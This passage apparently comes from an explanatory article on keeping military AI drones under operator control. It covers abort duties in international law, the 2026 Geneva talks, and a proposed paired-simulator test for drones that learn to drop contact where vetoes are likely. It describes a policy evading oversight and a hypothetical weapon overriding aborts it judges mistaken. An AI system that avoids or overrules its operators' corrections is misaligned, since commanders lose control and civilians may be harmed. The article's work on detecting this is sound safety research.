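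The memorandum calls for "controllable" AI, meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action, and for agencies to make research on this a priority. It also calls for contracts or other measures to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on. A manufacturer's secret off switch would break that rule, but an abort held by the operator's own commanders would not.

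An abort path outside the policy carries a command reliably, but somebody still has to send the command in time. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional commission in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that one person watching several systems could spot a bad recommendation and step in before it did harm, according to Military Times.

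### The duty to cancel an attack

International law already contains something close to an abort requirement. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Russia and Ukraine have joined the treaty. The United States has not, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers everyone bound by a similar rule of customary law, under which each side must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack.

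The article doesn't mention radio links. Armies have always fired shells that can't be recalled, and few lawyers would say that this breaks the rule. But a shell lands within a minute or two, while a loitering munition may search for much longer, which leaves more time for new facts to become apparent. Those facts also have to become apparent to someone who can act on them. An operator may learn that families have moved into a building after the drone has gone out of range, or the drone's camera may record the families while its software, trained to find radars, has no category for them.

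A drone that had learned to avoid contact would make the duty to cancel an attack harder to carry out when it applies. People would still bear that duty. A commander who knew the drone tended to avoid contact and launched it anyway would struggle to argue that cancelling the attack had not been feasible, since choosing another weapon would have kept it feasible. This argument rests on the duty's wording, and no court has tested it.

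### The Geneva talks

States could write a clearer duty into a new treaty, and more than 120 countries met in Geneva in November 2026 to discuss one. In October, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. The conference works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Mother Jones names the United States, Israel and Russia among the opponents of binding rules.

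Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that most states began the week in favour of negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday the proposal had become a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three they had been removed. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

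Løvold, who supports a treaty, calls this a setback that leaves Russia and the United States with a veto over any binding rule. But in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the mandate a "significant achievement" and says a binding instrument is still possible. During the two extra years, a group of government experts is to draft the instrument and recommend what legal force it should have.

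The dispute was about legal form, and none of the drafts Løvold describes addressed whether a weapon must obey an abort command. The closest proposal came from the ICRC, which wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. That ban would probably cover a weapon whose policy makes it drop out of contact more often when its operator is likely to object, if anyone could show that it did so.

### Should a weapon be able to refuse an order?

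Some critics of autonomous weapons worry that they would obey too readily. Soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly criminal orders, and sometimes they do. In its 2012 call for a ban, Human Rights Watch warned that a dictator could turn robots on his own people without fearing that they would refuse to fire. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had already proposed an "ethical governor", a component that blocks any attack that would break legal limits programmed in advance.

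A weapon can have this kind of refusal and still obey every abort, as long as the refusal can only stop an attack. The attack then goes ahead only if the operator permits it, the monitor finds no breach and the legal check passes. None of the three can restart an attack once it has been stopped. A right to continue, by contrast, would let the weapon attack despite an abort it judged to be a mistake, perhaps because sparing the air-defence site would leave friendly aircraft exposed.

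The earlier values, 10 points for a good attack and −30 for a bad one, show how much the direction matters. Suppose that in 100 missions an operator approves 80 attacks, four of them wrongly, and vetoes 20, one of them wrongly. Suppose also that the weapon's own legal check is right 90% of the time.

If the check can only stop attacks, it blocks an average of 3.6 bad attacks, saving 108 points, and 7.6 good ones, losing 76, for a net gain of 32. If it can also overrule vetoes, the overruled vetoes add an average of 0.9 good attacks, worth 9 points, and 1.9 bad ones, which lose 57, for a net loss of 48. A stop-only check would also lose points if the operator were careful enough that fewer than three of the 80 approvals were wrong. But when it wrongly stops an attack, the target is left standing, and a commander can send another drone the next day.

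Stopping a weapon can cause harm, so designers have to choose where an aborted munition comes down, and commanders may reasonably want a ship's anti-missile gun that never holds fire on its own.

The legal check should also be separate from the learned policy. Under the mission reward, a refusal loses 10 points, just as a veto does, so training would gradually remove the check. US policy does not clearly support refusal either. The White House memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but it defines that chain as one that exercises authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", which leaves some room for a check that blocks unlawful attacks.

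### A test for learned avoidance

An ordinary acceptance test would send some aborts and count how many the weapon obeyed, so it would miss a policy that obeys every command it receives but acts in ways that reduce how many it receives. Developers could test for both disobedience and this kind of avoidance by building on the simulator comparison described earlier, in which a frozen policy flies matched missions near homes, where vetoes are likely, and near empty sheds. The design below is a proposal, and no armed force is known to use it.

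In both missions of a pair, the operator stays silent until late in the approach, so any earlier difference in behaviour comes from what the policy learned to expect. The simulator records the route, the share of time with a working link and the images the drone sends. The operator then issues a veto at a time that varies between pairs, and the simulator records whether the policy complies.

Pairing makes the test far more sensitive. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, the drone loses contact in both missions in 150 pairs and in neither in 790. It loses contact only near homes in 45 pairs and only near sheds in 15. Overall, it loses contact in 19.5% of missions near homes and 16.5% of missions near sheds. If these were two unrelated sets of 1,000 missions, chance could explain the gap. But if the homes made no difference, the 60 pairs with different outcomes should split about 30 to 30, give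 or take four on each side, so a split of 45 to 15 is very unlikely to be chance.

Developers must also run the test with the trigger lock off. With the lock on, the weapon appears to obey every veto it receives, even if the policy would have ignored them all. The developers would then believe that the policy and the lock could each keep the weapon from firing after a veto, when only the lock could.

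A clean result means little unless the test can catch a drone that does avoid vetoes. Developers could check this by deliberately training one, in the simulator only, with a reward that favours evasion, and seeing whether the test flags it. The inequality from the running example also predicts the veto rate at which avoidance should begin. If evasion loses 3 points and the site is worth 10, evasion raises the expected reward only where the operator refuses more than 30% of attacks. A policy that loses contact only when the veto rate is around 30% or higher has probably learned to avoid vetoes, while one that loses contact at every rate is more likely to be hiding from radar.

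Real flights can confirm much less than simulated ones. If a drone obeys 30 aborts out of 30, its true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 aborts without a failure, which is practical in a simulator but not in real flights. Simulator results, however, depend on how accurately the simulator models radio. If simulated signals pass through hills, the policy can't learn to avoid abort commands by flying behind them, and the tests can't show whether it would.

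Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned the September hearing that small changes in a statistical system's inputs can produce very different outputs, Military Times reports. Swapping homes for sheds might therefore change a route for reasons unrelated to vetoes. Developers would need extra pairs that differ in something irrelevant to vetoes, such as roof colour, to learn how much routes vary anyway.

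Avoidance may show up only over hundreds of missions, so someone also has to keep counting cases after the weapon enters service. For a report published in October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office asked officials on ten military AI projects about this. The projects included weapons and tools for surveillance and planning. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, although Pentagon guidelines encourage it. Four said that their project's requirements did not match the guidelines. The office that teaches the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023. It had filled three of the posts by February 2026, and according to the report, the rest are expected to stay empty.
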